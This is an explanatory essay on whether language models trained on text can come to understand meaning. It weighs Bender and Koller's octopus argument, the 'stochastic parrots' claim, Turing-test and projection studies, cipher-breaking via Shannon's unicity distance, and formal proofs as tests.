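# Can language models trained on vast amounts of text come to understand meaning?

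## What the question asks

Language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT, are programs trained to predict the next piece of a text from what came before. Linguists, philosophers and computer scientists debate whether such programs can understand what their words mean, a question older than the technology. Descartes thought it inconceivable that a machine could arrange words into a fitting answer to whatever anyone said in its presence. Millière and Buckner (2026) recall his claim in *The Philosophy of Language Models* because language models now appear to challenge it. Since OpenAI's GPT-3 appeared in 2020, models have become able to converse on almost any topic and to pass short versions of Turing's test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by written conversation. Researchers who accept that models can do this still disagree about whether it involves any understanding.

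Current language models process far more text than any person could read. Some writers hold that this difference in quantity leads to a difference in kind, a new way of finding meaning. Their opponents reply that the meaning in a model's output comes from the people who read it. Both sides are describing models trained by the same procedure.

### How a model learns from text

A program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token. The widely used textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with the words "So long and thanks for". Its example model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To write text, the program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end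 and recalculates the probabilities. After "all" is added, the probability of "the" rises to 0.77.

The model is a neural network, made of layers of simple units joined by adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. Nearly all current models use a design called the transformer. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers, then at each layer adds information from other relevant tokens. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", the numbers for "it" can include information from "class".

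At the start the weights are random and the predictions are worthless. Training improves them with text that already exists, since such text supplies the right answer at every position, namely the token that actually came next. The measure of error is the loss:

loss = −log₂ p(actual next token)

The loss is measured in bits when the logarithm is to base 2. If the model gives the actual next token a probability of 0.1, the loss is about 3.3 bits. An optimisation algorithm calculates whether a slightly higher or lower value of each weight would have reduced the loss, and shifts the weight a little in that direction. If, after many such shifts, the model gives the same token in the same place a probability of 0.5, the loss has fallen to 1 bit. Each doubling of the probability lowers the loss by one bit, and a probability of 1 gives a loss of zero.

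The average loss never reaches zero over a large body of text, because people don't always write the same thing after the same words. If half of all writers continued a phrase with one word and half with another, the best possible model would give each word a probability of 0.5 and still lose 1 bit every time. Training therefore pulls a model towards what people write, whether or not it is true. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of "The professor said that he". A model trained on many such sentences may come to associate professors with men.

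*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives a training run of 33 trillion tokens for the larger one, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active for any one token. Someone who read 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would get through about 44 million words a year, so even if a token were worth only half a word, reading that much text would take more than 370,000 years. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI systems, lists a dataset of about 370 billion units of text for GPT-3, roughly a hundredth as much. Computation has grown faster still, by about five times a year since 2020 according to Epoch AI. The largest run in its summary, for xAI's model Grok 4, took around 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetical operations, compared with about 3 × 10²³ for GPT-3. "Scale" is the usual word for the size of the model, its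 training text and the computation together.

Prediction on this mass of text, called pretraining, is only the first stage in making a chatbot. It produces what Millière and Buckner describe as a completion engine, which is good at continuing text but bad at following instructions. Developers then train it further on sample questions with good answers, and on responses that people have ranked. Recent systems also practise on tasks with feedback, and many take in pictures. The 45 trillion tokens reported in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), which describes a later DeepSeek model, include images as well as text. A text-only model is one that has had none of these extras, so a finished chatbot's success on a test of understanding does not by itself show what it could learn from text alone.

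### Form, meaning and intent

Form is the observable side of language, such as sounds or letters on a page. A communicative intent is what a speaker wants to convey or bring about by saying something. *Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) defines meaning as the relation between form and communicative intent. Understanding is recovering the intent from the form.

Bender and Koller, both computational linguists, also put this in symbols. Let E be the set of expressions in a language and I the set of communicative intents. Meaning is then a relation M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (e, i) in which the expression e can serve to evoke the intent i, and to understand e is to find the right i. A dictionary instead records something closer to conventional meaning, the part that stays constant across all uses of an expression. The listener has to combine this with knowledge of the situation to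 work out the intent. Bender and Koller take the example "The photographer asked me to do a Napoleon for the camera" from the psychologist Herbert Clark. The conventional meaning of "Napoleon" is the French emperor, but the listener has to work out that the speaker means a pose with one hand inside the coat.

On this definition, one side of the relation lies outside language, in what people want and in the world they want it in. A system that has received only form therefore starts without much of what it needs to understand meaning. Other theorists take the meaning of a word to be its conceptual role, the part it plays in inference and in relation to other words, and much of that role appears in text. So the choice of definition influences the answer, and some of the disagreement about language models is a much older disagreement about meaning.

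### The argument from scale and its rival

The argument for understanding from scale has no canonical version. Its holders include the literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles, in *Cognitive Modes and Their Relation to Large Language Models (LLMs)*, and it comes down to four steps:

1. Text carries traces of what people mean.
2. Predicting text well requires modelling those traces.
3. At sufficient scale this modelling changes in kind.
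4. The result deserves to be called understanding, even if it is unlike ours.

Few dispute that text carries traces of meaning. Jurafsky and Martin give examples of what a model could learn by predicting the last word of ordinary sentences. From "With roses, dahlias, and peonies, I was surrounded by flowers", it could learn that all three are kinds of flower. From "The room wasn't just big it was enormous", it could learn that "enormous" is stronger than "big". Other sentences could teach it the square root of 4 or the author of *A Room of One's Own*. Even Bender and Koller describe text as a projection of communicative intents into form, but they deny that anyone could recover those intents from the forms alone.

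The best-known statement about prediction comes from Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, who told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in March 2023 that "Predicting the next token well means that you understand the underlying reality". Sutskever reasoned that people's words come from their thoughts, feelings and ideas, so a system that compresses the statistics of those words has to capture something of what produced them. His claim depends mostly on the word "well". Millière and Buckner use the phrase "The keys to the cabinet" to explain how researchers test grammar. A model that matched each verb to the nearest noun would often be right, since the nearest noun is often the subject, but here it would predict "is" instead of "are" and its loss would be higher. To get such cases right as well, it must keep track of which noun is the subject. Training a model to lower its loss therefore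 pushes it to replace shortcuts with something closer to the real structure. Experiments are needed to show how far this extends, from grammar to facts to what a writer had in mind.

A model might also improve by fractions of a bit without any change in the kind of modelling it does. Sahlgren and Carlsson (2021), in *The Singleton Fallacy*, asked whether a trillion-parameter model trained on all the world's collected texts would be enough for true understanding, or whether something else was needed. They added that it was unclear what "true" understanding would be. DeepSeek's larger model has since passed a trillion parameters, but the question is still open, partly because it depends on what "understanding" means. Someone could accept every finding about what large models do and still reserve the word for creatures that have intentions and can recognise them in others, while someone else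 could apply it to any system that draws the right inferences. Measurements can make one usage look more strained than the other, but they can't settle which is right.

The rival claim is that the output seems to make sense because readers, who are so used to finding an intent behind words, supply one where there is none. As Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) wrote in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, "coherence is in fact in the eye of the beholder." This claim is about readers and doesn't by itself settle what goes on in the model, since a reader may read too much into a text that also has real structure behind it. But if the claim is right, the impression of being understood, which is the evidence most chatbot users have, is very weak evidence that the model understands.

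### Three things a difference in quality may mean

People who say that scale makes a qualitative difference may mean any of three things. Large models may be able to do things that small ones cannot. They may make their predictions using new internal mechanisms. Or their words may mean something independently of any reader. People switch between these claims without noticing, but each needs its own evidence.

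A test score can show that a model has an ability, but more than one mechanism could produce that score. Bender and Koller cite an experiment by Niven and Kao on BERT, a 2018 Google language model that did surprisingly well on a test of reasoning about arguments. BERT had been relying on cue words that hinted at the right answer. When Niven and Kao added versions of the test items with one part negated, so that the cue words were spread evenly over right and wrong answers, its score fell to chance. Today's models are far stronger than BERT, but it is no safer to infer the cause of their scores, especially when the test, or something like it, was in the training text. The philosopher Ned Block imagined an extreme case, a machine that converses by looking up replies in a giant database of every possible exchange. It would have the ability to converse but nothing that anyone would call thought.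 Millière and Buckner point out that language models are not literally like this, because they produce text that is not in their training data and have a limited capacity to memorise. This rules out the giant database, but a model could still rely on a large stock of shortcuts.

The opposite inference is just as weak. Millière and Buckner call the inference from "this system learned by predicting tokens" to "all it does is predict tokens" the "redescription fallacy". Training on prediction shaped the model's weights, but finding out what the weights came to do in order to predict tokens requires looking inside the model. A failed test can also mislead, since some unrelated feature of the task may keep a system from showing a capacity it has.

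Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to read from a language model's internal activity whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. In one experiment that Millière and Buckner describe, erasing this information made the model get verbs wrong. This shows that the activity carries the information and that the model uses it, which is more than a test score can show. It does not yet show that the activity means "plural" in the sense in which a word means something, because what means something can also be wrong. If a state in a frog's brain responds to flies and occasionally to bees, one can say that it represents flies and is sometimes mistaken, or that it represents flies-or-bees and is never mistaken. The causes alone do not settle which description is right. Many philosophers therefore appeal to function, saying that the state has the job of detecting flies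 because evolution selected it for that. Training might play the part of evolution for a language model. Even so, grammatical number is a fact about words, and a mechanism that has the job of tracking words need not be about anything beyond them.

Meaning that is independent of any reader may not depend on a model's mechanisms. Some philosophers discussed in Millière and Buckner's survey hold that a name refers to a thing through a chain of use that leads back to it, whatever the present speaker knows or believes. If a model can join such a chain by training on human text, its word "Paris" refers to the city. A small, less capable model trained on the same text would seem to have joined the chain too. On that view, a model's words could mean something without a reader to interpret them, regardless of the model's scale.

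## How much of the coherence the reader supplies

Bender, Gebru and two co-authors wrote in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* that coherence is in the eye of the beholder. If so, more fluent output from a larger model proves little about whether it understands meaning, because the fluency only helps readers make sense of the text.

### The argument of 2021

The argument starts with how people understand each other. Two people in conversation share common ground, the knowledge that each has and knows the other has. Each also tracks what the other seems to believe and want. This lets them leave much unsaid. For example, a guest sitting by an open window can ask the host to close it by remarking that it is cold.

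Bender, Gebru and their co-authors say that people use the same faculties when they read. Readers form a partial picture of the writer, even if the writer is a stranger, and use that picture to interpret the words. They do this without first checking that a person wrote the text, because people are predisposed to take language as conveying meaning and intent, whether or not it does.

A language model's text, the argument continues, has no communicative intent behind it, nor any model of the world or of the reader's state of mind, because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. On this view, when a reader grasps something the text only implies, only the reader has any meaning in mind. The term "stochastic parrot" ("stochastic" means involving chance) therefore describes a system that works by "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according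 to how likely they are to combine.

In one of the paper's examples, GPT-3 answered a question about the leader of the Wagner group, a Russian mercenary company, with a connected biography that included postings and dates. Most readers would assume the writer had looked these up. Another example shows the harm such a reading can do. A Palestinian man wrote "good morning" in Arabic on Facebook, the site's software translated it into Hebrew as "attack them", and Israeli police arrested him. They had read an intent into the translation that the man did not have.

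Experiments can test the claims about people, but the claim about the model depends on what a program can get from text. Bender and Koller explore this question in a thought experiment about an octopus that taps an undersea cable.

In *Consciousness, normativity, and intrinsic meaning in large language models*, Krzanowski (2025) argues that the apparent meaning of a model's output is a human projection. He imagines a person who copies Egyptian hieroglyphs without being able to read them. The copyist is conscious and draws each sign on purpose, but the signs mean nothing to the copyist, though an Egyptologist can read them. Krzanowski concludes that neither consciousness nor purposeful action is enough for meaning. He also borrows the philosopher Hilary Putnam's example of an ant that wanders over sand and happens to trace a likeness of Winston Churchill.

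These two examples don't support the same conclusion. The observer supplies the likeness in the sand, since the ant's path had nothing to do with Churchill. But the Egyptologist recovers a meaning that a scribe gave the hieroglyphs and the copy preserved. So even if whoever or whatever produced a text meant nothing by it, its meaning may not come from the reader. Language models learn from text that people wrote and meant, so they are more like the copyist than the ant, unless someone shows that the sense in their output is as accidental as the ant's portrait.

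### Evidence that readers project

The classic case is ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum published at MIT in 1966. ELIZA searched the user's sentence for a keyword and put the rest of the sentence into a template. "I am unhappy" might come back as "How long have you been unhappy?", and if ELIZA found no keyword, it replied with something like "Please go on". Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist, which suited the program because a therapist can answer questions with questions and needs no knowledge of the world. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, tried it and after a few exchanges asked him to leave the room. ELIZA had almost no facts or memory, so users supplied nearly all the understanding they saw in it.

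ELIZA has since become a standard baseline in Turing tests. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023) reports that ELIZA did better than GPT-3.5 and than GPT-4 under several sets of instructions. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2024) had each judge talk for five minutes with either a person or a program. Judges took GPT-4 for a human 54% of the time and ELIZA 22% of the time. They recognised real people as human only 67% of the time, so they failed to recognise a human mind in about a third of cases.

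ELIZA's 22% gives a rough idea of how much coherence readers supply when the text offers almost no help, though some of it must be guesswork. Since the judges who talked to GPT-4 were no more inclined to project than those who talked to ELIZA, the gap between 22% and GPT-4's 54% came from something in the text. It need not have been anything like understanding, because Jones and Bergen found that style and social or emotional manner mattered more than intelligence in the traditional sense.

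*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reports a later experiment that shows this more clearly. Judges talked to a person and a program at the same time and then picked the one they thought was human. They picked GPT-4.5, which had been instructed to adopt a humanlike persona, over the actual person 73% of the time. They picked the two baselines, ELIZA and GPT-4o, 23% and 21% of the time. GPT-4o can translate, summarise and write programs, none of which ELIZA can do, so a test that scores them about equally is measuring something other than what they understand.

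Readers will find depth even without a conversation. In *On the reception and detection of pseudo-profound bullshit*, Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues (2015) showed people syntactically correct sentences that a program had assembled from random buzzwords. University of Waterloo's *Why people think total nonsense is really deep* quotes one of them, "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena", and reports that nearly 300 participants in the first part of the study gave such sentences an average profundity rating of 2.6 on a scale from 1 to 5. This is as close as an experiment is likely to come to Putnam's ant. The task also made it easy for the sentences to seem profound, because nobody had to say what they meant or do anything with them.

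People also apply social habits to machines without necessarily believing anything about a machine's mind. Rao, Wu and Cai (2025) describe a study by Clifford Nass and colleagues in *Neural Dynamics of AI-attributed Irony Reveal a Partial Intentional Stance*. Participants rated a computer's performance more highly when that computer asked for the rating than when a different computer or a paper questionnaire did, as if to spare the first computer's feelings.

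Rao and colleagues separated the reader's contribution from the text's by giving two groups the same short dialogues but telling them different things about the speakers. They told 29 Mandarin speakers that the dialogues were between a person and an AI companion, and told 30 others that both speakers were human. The researchers had written all the dialogues themselves. In a typical ironic one, a speaker says "I ate fried chicken all day today" and the reply is "You ate so healthily!" Participants later classified the replies that didn't fit. Those who believed the replies came from a human chose irony 842 times and misunderstanding 177 times. Those who believed they came from an AI chose irony 634 times and misunderstanding 455 times. Since everyone saw 40 ironic dialogues, participants chose irony in about 70% of cases for the human and 55% for the AI.

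Readers thus took the same words as intentional or mistaken depending on who they thought had produced them, much as the 2021 argument predicts. But they ascribed less intent to the AI than to the human, and earlier brain-recording studies that Rao and colleagues review suggest that people expect a language model to make factual errors but use good grammar. The participants' classifications are firmer evidence than Rao and colleagues' own brain recordings, which are harder to interpret. A late brain response to irony, which researchers associate with the effort of giving up the literal reading, measured 0.35 microvolts for the AI and 0.62 for the human, and Rao and colleagues take the smaller figure as a sign that readers ascribed less intent. Yet the response was also smaller among participants who trusted AI more, and there they take it as a sign of easier comprehension.

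What people say they believe about language models is fairly easy to change. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) showed 470 participants either no video or one of under five minutes that presented models as machines, tools or companions. Participants then rated models on 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions or feeling tired, from 1 ("not at all") to 7. Those who saw the companion video gave an average rating of 2.76, and the others 2.40. The effect appeared again when the study was repeated with 604 people nine months later. In every group, people distinguished between kinds of capacity. Cognitive ones, such as remembering or reasoning, averaged 4.60, emotional ones 1.75 and bodily ones 1.12.

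In one survey, cited by a paper in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 67% of US residents attributed some level of consciousness to ChatGPT. Most experts think that current chatbots are not conscious or that the evidence is inconclusive, according to the philosophical paper *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026). It also notes that little is known about the states of mind behind answers like those in the survey. Some respondents may firmly believe that ChatGPT is conscious, while others may only be reporting how a conversation felt. Being conscious is also different from understanding a sentence, so people who are wrong about a chatbot's consciousness could still be right about whether it understands.

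The experiments leave little doubt that readers project meaning onto a text, and that how much they project depends on the text's label and style. None of them shows how much sense the text would make without this projection.

### What the authors say now

Two of the four authors returned to the phrase in 2026. Margaret Mitchell, who appears on the 2021 paper as Shmargaret Shmitchell, published *No, AI Is Not a Stochastic Parrot* in March. Mitchell applies the phrase to language models but not to AI systems, since a model may be only one of a system's components. In Mitchell's account, the parroting lies in learning by prediction, and a model later repeats short spans that make a probable continuation, seldom whole texts. Mitchell is mainly concerned that people associate fluent language with intelligence and so conclude, without good reason, that a fluent program is intelligent.

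Bender followed in May with *Stochastic Parrots: Frequently Unasked Questions*, which answers common misreadings. She had already extended the argument to the field's vocabulary. In January, Bender (2026) argued in *Artificial Intelligence* that the term "AI" covers unrelated technologies, from protein prediction to chess programs, and that people who think one thing does all of this will imagine something that can learn flexibly. Bender and Inie (2026), in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, object to saying that a chatbot makes mistakes or even answers questions, because such wording hides how different these systems are from human minds.

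Chen and colleagues' results support this only in part. A video describing models as companions raised people's estimates of the models' mental capacities, but videos describing them as machines or tools did not lower those estimates below those of people who saw no video. The machine video did, however, make participants less likely to follow an answer that contradicted itself.

Mitchell's restriction matters because people now use the phrase for several claims, some of which have held up better than others. Some people mean that a model recombines stored word sequences by frequency, as older programs did when they predicted each word from the previous four or so. Bender, Gebru and their co-authors knew the difference between those programs and transformers, but "haphazardly stitching" describes the older programs better. The description is hard to reconcile with evidence such as the experiment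 in which erasing a model's information about whether subjects were singular or plural impaired its verb agreement. Others mean that a model's competence will collapse once a task departs from its training data, a prediction that has become less accurate with each generation of models. Still others mean that nobody is accountable for what the text says. That claim concerns the people and companies around the model, so it would hold whatever the model's ability. An opponent can refute the first claim and a defender of the phrase can respond by asserting the last, without either noticing that they are discussing different claims.

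People also disagree about which models the phrase fits. The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026), an essay in an online magazine, grants that the phrase described systems trained only to predict the next token, but objects to applying it to current chatbots, whose makers have trained them a good deal further.

The writer and artist Eryk Salvaggio takes "stochastic parrot" to mean a system that produces fluent text without informed intention or accountability. In *🎯🦜*, an October blog post, Salvaggio (2026) goes through the key passage of the 2021 paper sentence by sentence. Salvaggio accepts that a language model has no intent of its own, because it writes only when prompted and carries out the purposes of its maker and user. Salvaggio is more qualified about whether a language model has a model of the world. A chatbot with access to a live timetable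 can confirm that a train has left, but it receives that information as more text, so Salvaggio thinks little has changed at the level of meaning.

Salvaggio has most trouble with the claim that no model of the reader lies behind the text. Companies tune their models on human ratings of responses, so a whole industry adjusts the output to an imagined reader. Salvaggio also notes that the premise about training data is easy to object to, because much of the text on the internet is people sharing thoughts with someone. He answers that the data preserve the form of that sharing but leave out the intent, and that a dog can go to church without being Catholic. This answer assumes that intent leaves too little trace in form for a model to recover, which is what the two sides disagree about. In a separate post, *on flocks*, Salvaggio steps back from the parrot as a description of systems made of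 several cooperating agents and prefers the term "stochastic flocks".

### Tests without a sympathetic reader

If readers supply the coherence in a model's output, the model should do badly at tasks where success doesn't depend on their interpretation, such as programming. A program that adds up a list of prices either gives the right total or doesn't, however generously someone reads its code. Yet current models write a great deal of working code, including most of the code at the leading AI companies.

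Formal proofs are a stricter test. Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians write proofs in enough detail for a computer to check them. The checker accepts a step only if it follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, so a step that merely sounds right fails. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI reported that month in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* that the proof was ready on 18 October and a Lean version followed the next day. The result settles the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. That conjecture is about how little room one needs to turn a needle around, and human mathematicians did not prove the three-dimensional case until 2025. People still had to confirm that the formal statement expresses the local smoothing conjecture, which takes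 a reader who understands both, but the computer could check the thousands of small inferences between the assumptions and the conclusion without such a reader.

Old ciphers are a subtler case, because a person judges whether the result makes sense. AFP reported in *'Mixed feelings': AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (October 2026) that an engineer, Carter Church, had used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to decode an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals in six hours. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, said that people using AI had cracked most of the list since mid-September. A sceptic could suspect the solvers of reading sense into noise. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, worked out in the 1940s how to tell when this is a serious possibility.

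A simple substitution cipher replaces each letter of the alphabet with another. Its key is a rearrangement of the 26 letters, so there are 26! possible keys, about 4 × 10²⁶, and choosing one takes log₂(26!) ≈ 88.4 bits of information. If all letters in English were equally likely and independent, each would carry log₂ 26 ≈ 4.7 bits. In real English, context makes most letters easy to guess, so a letter carries only about 1.5 bits, which is also roughly the average loss per letter of a very good predictor. The difference of 3.2 bits per letter is the redundancy of English.

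Redundancy determines how rare sensible text is. Of all possible strings of n letters, only about one in 2^(3.2n) reads as English. If a wrong key turns the ciphertext into a more or less random string, the number of wrong keys that should give a sensible reading by accident is

26! × 2^(−3.2n) ≈ 2^(88.4 − 3.2n)

Shannon's unicity distance is the length at which this number falls to one. Here it is 88.4 / 3.2, or about 28 letters. Each additional letter makes an accident about nine times less likely.

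| Length of the message | Wrong keys expected to give sensible English |
|---|---|
| 20 letters | about 22 million |
| 28 letters | about 0.4 |
| 35 letters | about 1 in 13 million |
| 40 letters | about 1 in 800 billion |

Finding a sensible message in 20 letters of ciphertext shows very little, since the reader could have found millions of others. A sensible message found in 40 letters was already in the text and not supplied by the reader. The estimate favours the sceptic by overcounting the possible messages, because it treats keys as different even when they disagree only about letters that don't occur in the message.

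A solver can still project meaning onto a text that is too short for its key, because unicity distance grows in proportion to the size of the key. If a key took 5,000 bits to specify, as it might in a code with separate numbers for many words and syllables, the solver would need nearly 1,600 letters of text. A solver who may also rearrange letters or skip inconvenient ones is in effect using a longer key, and may never have enough text. This happened to William Newbold, a philosopher who announced in 1921 that he could read the Voynich manuscript, a medieval book in an unknown script. His method left so many choices open that it could yield almost any message, as the scholar John Manly showed ten years later. A solution found with AI deserves the same scrutiny. It is convincing when a fixed key makes sense of a long text throughout.

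By this standard, one of Bender's stronger statements is wrong if she meant it literally. The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a 'stochastic parrot'* quotes her telling an audience that when a model's output is correct, "that is just by chance", and comparing it to a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers. A key picked at random would be right once in 4 × 10²⁶ attempts. She may have meant that models aren't trained to produce truth, so true and false sentences come out of the same process. This is a reasonable description of pretraining, but it doesn't make the correct answers accidental, just as it's no accident that eyes focus even though evolution has no goal.

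### The sceptic's replies

A sceptic can grant all this and point out that a simple search program can break a cipher without understanding the message. The program starts with a random key, decodes the message and scores the result by how common its four-letter sequences are in English. Then it swaps two letters of the key, keeps the swap if the score goes up, and repeats this a few thousand times. Given a few hundred letters, it usually finds the solution in seconds.

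This is correct, and it shows that ruling out projection does not establish understanding. Anyone who makes this argument also accepts that a machine can find real structure in a text without a reader's help. It is difficult to judge from the outside how much more the models did. People with ordinary search programs had presumably failed to solve the ciphers on Tomokiyo's list, and with an old letter the solver may have to work out the type of cipher, the language and the clerk's errors before a search can begin. On the other hand, people chose the letters and may have steered the work.

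A skeptic can reply that a formal proof is itself form. Lean checks strings of symbols against rules, and would do so equally well if the symbols stood for nothing. Bender, Gebru and their co-authors allowed for this kind of success when they wrote that models succeed only at tasks that can be approached by manipulating linguistic form. But if proving the local smoothing conjecture is such a task, they conceded much more than it seemed in 2021. Logicians designed formal systems so that manipulating symbols correctly would preserve truth, whatever the symbols are about. Finding a proof is also much harder than checking one. If every step offered only ten options, there would be 10¹⁰⁰ ways to write the first hundred steps, so a system that finds a long proof must be very good at judging which steps are worth trying. Whether that skill amounts to understanding the mathematics depends on what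 goes on inside the model, which Lean does not check.

Finally, the systems that produced these results had learned from more than text, so their achievements are poor evidence about the text-only models that the 2021 paper described. This reply successfully defends the original claim, but only by limiting it to a kind of model that hardly any chatbot user now encounters. Mitchell's distinction between models and systems tends to limit the claim in the same way.

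### Where projection explains the impression

Projection remains a good explanation where the reader is the only judge, as is mostly the case with essays, advice and conversation about oneself. Someone who tells a chatbot about a bereavement and feels understood by its reply has nothing else to check that feeling against. Weizenbaum's secretary may have felt much the same about a program that turned her own sentences into questions. The feeling may be justified in one case and not in another, but in both it is weak evidence that the program understands.

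Many uses of language models fall between a consoling message and a Lean proof. A reader can compare a chatbot's summary of a contract with the contract, and a cook can try its recipe. Every such comparison makes the verdict depend less on the reader's impression. Krzanowski observes, probably rightly, that a model trained on grammatical nonsense would write as fluently as any other, but its summaries would not match any contract, and it would not break ciphers. These tests, unlike fluency, can distinguish it from a model trained on text that people had meant, and the difference is what the latter learned from that text.

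The meaning of the 1809 letter came from its author, who had something to tell a general, and not from its modern reader or GPT-6 Astra. His word order survived the cipher and two centuries. On Bender and Koller's definition, deciphering the letter does not amount to understanding it, because the model turned one string of symbols into another. A reader still has to work out what the author wanted, but that reader is interpreting a message, as the general once did, rather than inventing one.

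## Whether text alone contains enough to learn meaning

The best-known argument against understanding in computers comes from the philosopher John Searle. In *Minds, Brains and Programs* (1980), he imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. He knows no Chinese, but the rules tell him which symbols to hand back in response to those that come in, based only on their shapes. The rules work so well that Chinese speakers outside believe he understands the language. He is doing what a computer does when it runs a program, yet he understands none of the Chinese. Searle concludes that running a program is never enough by itself for intentionality, the philosophical term for being about something.

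Searle does not ask where the rules came from, but presumably someone who knew Chinese wrote them, whereas a language model gets its rules from training on text. Nonzero's *Yes, AIs 'understand' things*, an essay in an online newsletter, uses this difference against Searle. It argues that since nobody gave the model a rulebook, the model had to build its own map of words, on which "shoe" lies closer to "boot" than to "tree", and that such a map is a kind of semantics. Bender and Koller draw the opposite conclusion from the same difference. They argue that if both the finished system and the process that built it had access only to form, its rules will never be good enough. Searle's conclusion would hold however well the machine conversed, but evidence can count against Bender and Koller's, because they predict that a system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive test.

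Bender and Koller hold that text alone contains too little information to learn either of two relations. The first, M, pairs expressions with communicative intents. The second, C ⊆ E × S, pairs each expression of a language such as English with its conventional meaning. Conventional meanings also connect with something outside language, for instance because one can check whether a sentence is true of a situation.

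### The octopus and the Java programs

In their thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and cannot see the islands, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns, and in time it can predict how B will answer A. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering in B's place.

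Bender and Koller accept that the octopus could make small talk by producing new sentences of the kind B used to send, because small talk is mainly social and doesn't have to fit any particular facts about the islands. Few people would dispute their premise that coherent text is enough for small talk.

Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building it and asks for B's experiences and suggestions. The octopus has noticed that "coconut" and "rope" occur in the same contexts as "mango" and "nail", and that B often answered messages about such things with "Cool idea, great job!" It sends this reply, and A may well be satisfied. Bender and Koller say that A alone gives the reply its meaning. They assume that the octopus has nothing better to offer because it doesn't know what the words refer to and so can't build the device. But A also asked for suggestions, and an engineer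 could make some without handling the materials. An octopus that had seen enough messages about ropes stretching and branches snapping might suggest a thicker branch.

Finally, a bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. Bender and Koller say the octopus would fail here because the task requires accurately mapping words to real things, reasoning, and thinking creatively. Their argument depends mostly on this premise, which is open to question. The octopus only has to send back words, and A can match them to the sticks. The story was meant to settle whether anyone could work out the right words without ever having connected "stick" with a stick, but the premise already assumes they could not.

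When Bender and Koller gave A's plea to GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, it replied "You're not going to get away with this!" Within months of their paper, the blogger Gwern Branwen got reasonable-sounding advice about bears from GPT-3. Julian Michael, in *To Dissect an Octopus* (2020), a long analysis of the debate, thinks neither result decides much. GPT-3 may have been recalling official wildlife advice, and Bender and Koller meant the scenes as illustrations. They claim only that a system trained on form would fail some test. This claim is weak, as Michael points out, and it is hard to refute because a system that has passed every test so far might still fail the next one.

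Bender and Koller's second thought experiment is easier to assess because a program in the language Java has an exact meaning, which is the function that takes its inputs to its outputs. Suppose a model trains on all the Java code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, but never sees a program run. Someone then asks it what a certain program will output. Bender and Koller call this test ridiculous and say that is their point, because the text of a program doesn't include information on how to execute it.

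That premise is a factual claim about GitHub, and colleagues told Bender and Koller it was wrong, because programmers also publish unit tests. These are short pieces of code that check other code, such as `assertEquals(square(7), 49)`. Bender and Koller replied that a learner could use these tests only if its developer had equipped it to identify and interpret them, which would amount to giving it more than form. Michael answers that the learner needs no special equipment. If the text so far is `assertEquals(square(7),` then the best prediction of what comes next is 49, so predicting the text and working out the function's value are the same task. Code also contains less obvious clues. For example, programs usually pick items from a list by number, and the number nearly always lies within the length of the list, which is evidence about the arithmetic that produced it. But Michael cautions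 that programmers don't choose their test cases at random, and a learner may be unable to separate their habits from the rules of Java.

### Inferring what the text does not show

Michael argues that even if meaning is not in the text, it might still be learned from text, because statisticians routinely infer things that are not in their data. Suppose a program is given only the number of umbrellas a shop sold each day. If rainy and dry days come in runs, the program can infer that there are two kinds of day, how long runs of each kind tend to last, and which kind any given day probably was. It cannot infer which kind is called rainy, but one more bit of information would settle that, since there are only two ways to assign the labels.

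Michael applies this to colour words. In his version, the octopus has worked out from conversation where every colour word lies on three scales, from light to dark, warm to cool and saturated to washed out, without knowing what any of these six terms look like. It then swims ashore, and A shows it an example of each of the six. Now it can pick out lavender without ever having been shown anything lavender. Michael says it learned the word's meaning "partly underwater, and partly on land." Bender acknowledged in the discussion of the paper that a "toe hold" together with the structure of language could in principle take a learner a long way. If so, the interesting question is how much of meaning a learner can get from text and how small the toehold can be.

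One can still insist that the octopus knew no meanings until it came ashore. Michael reports that Bender has called it a category error to attribute an understanding of meaning to a system that has seen only form. On that reading, the conclusion follows from the definition, since meaning relates language to something outside it, and the octopus never had access to that. But the definition doesn't settle whether the octopus could give good advice about bears. Bender and Koller need a further argument to predict that it couldn't, and they sometimes waver between the definition and the prediction. They discuss programs that learn to translate from separate collections of text in two languages, without any example translations. They write that if these programs became as accurate as ones trained on translations, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. They then suggest that accurate translation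 may not require understanding after all, which preserves their definition but gives up a possible test of their prediction.

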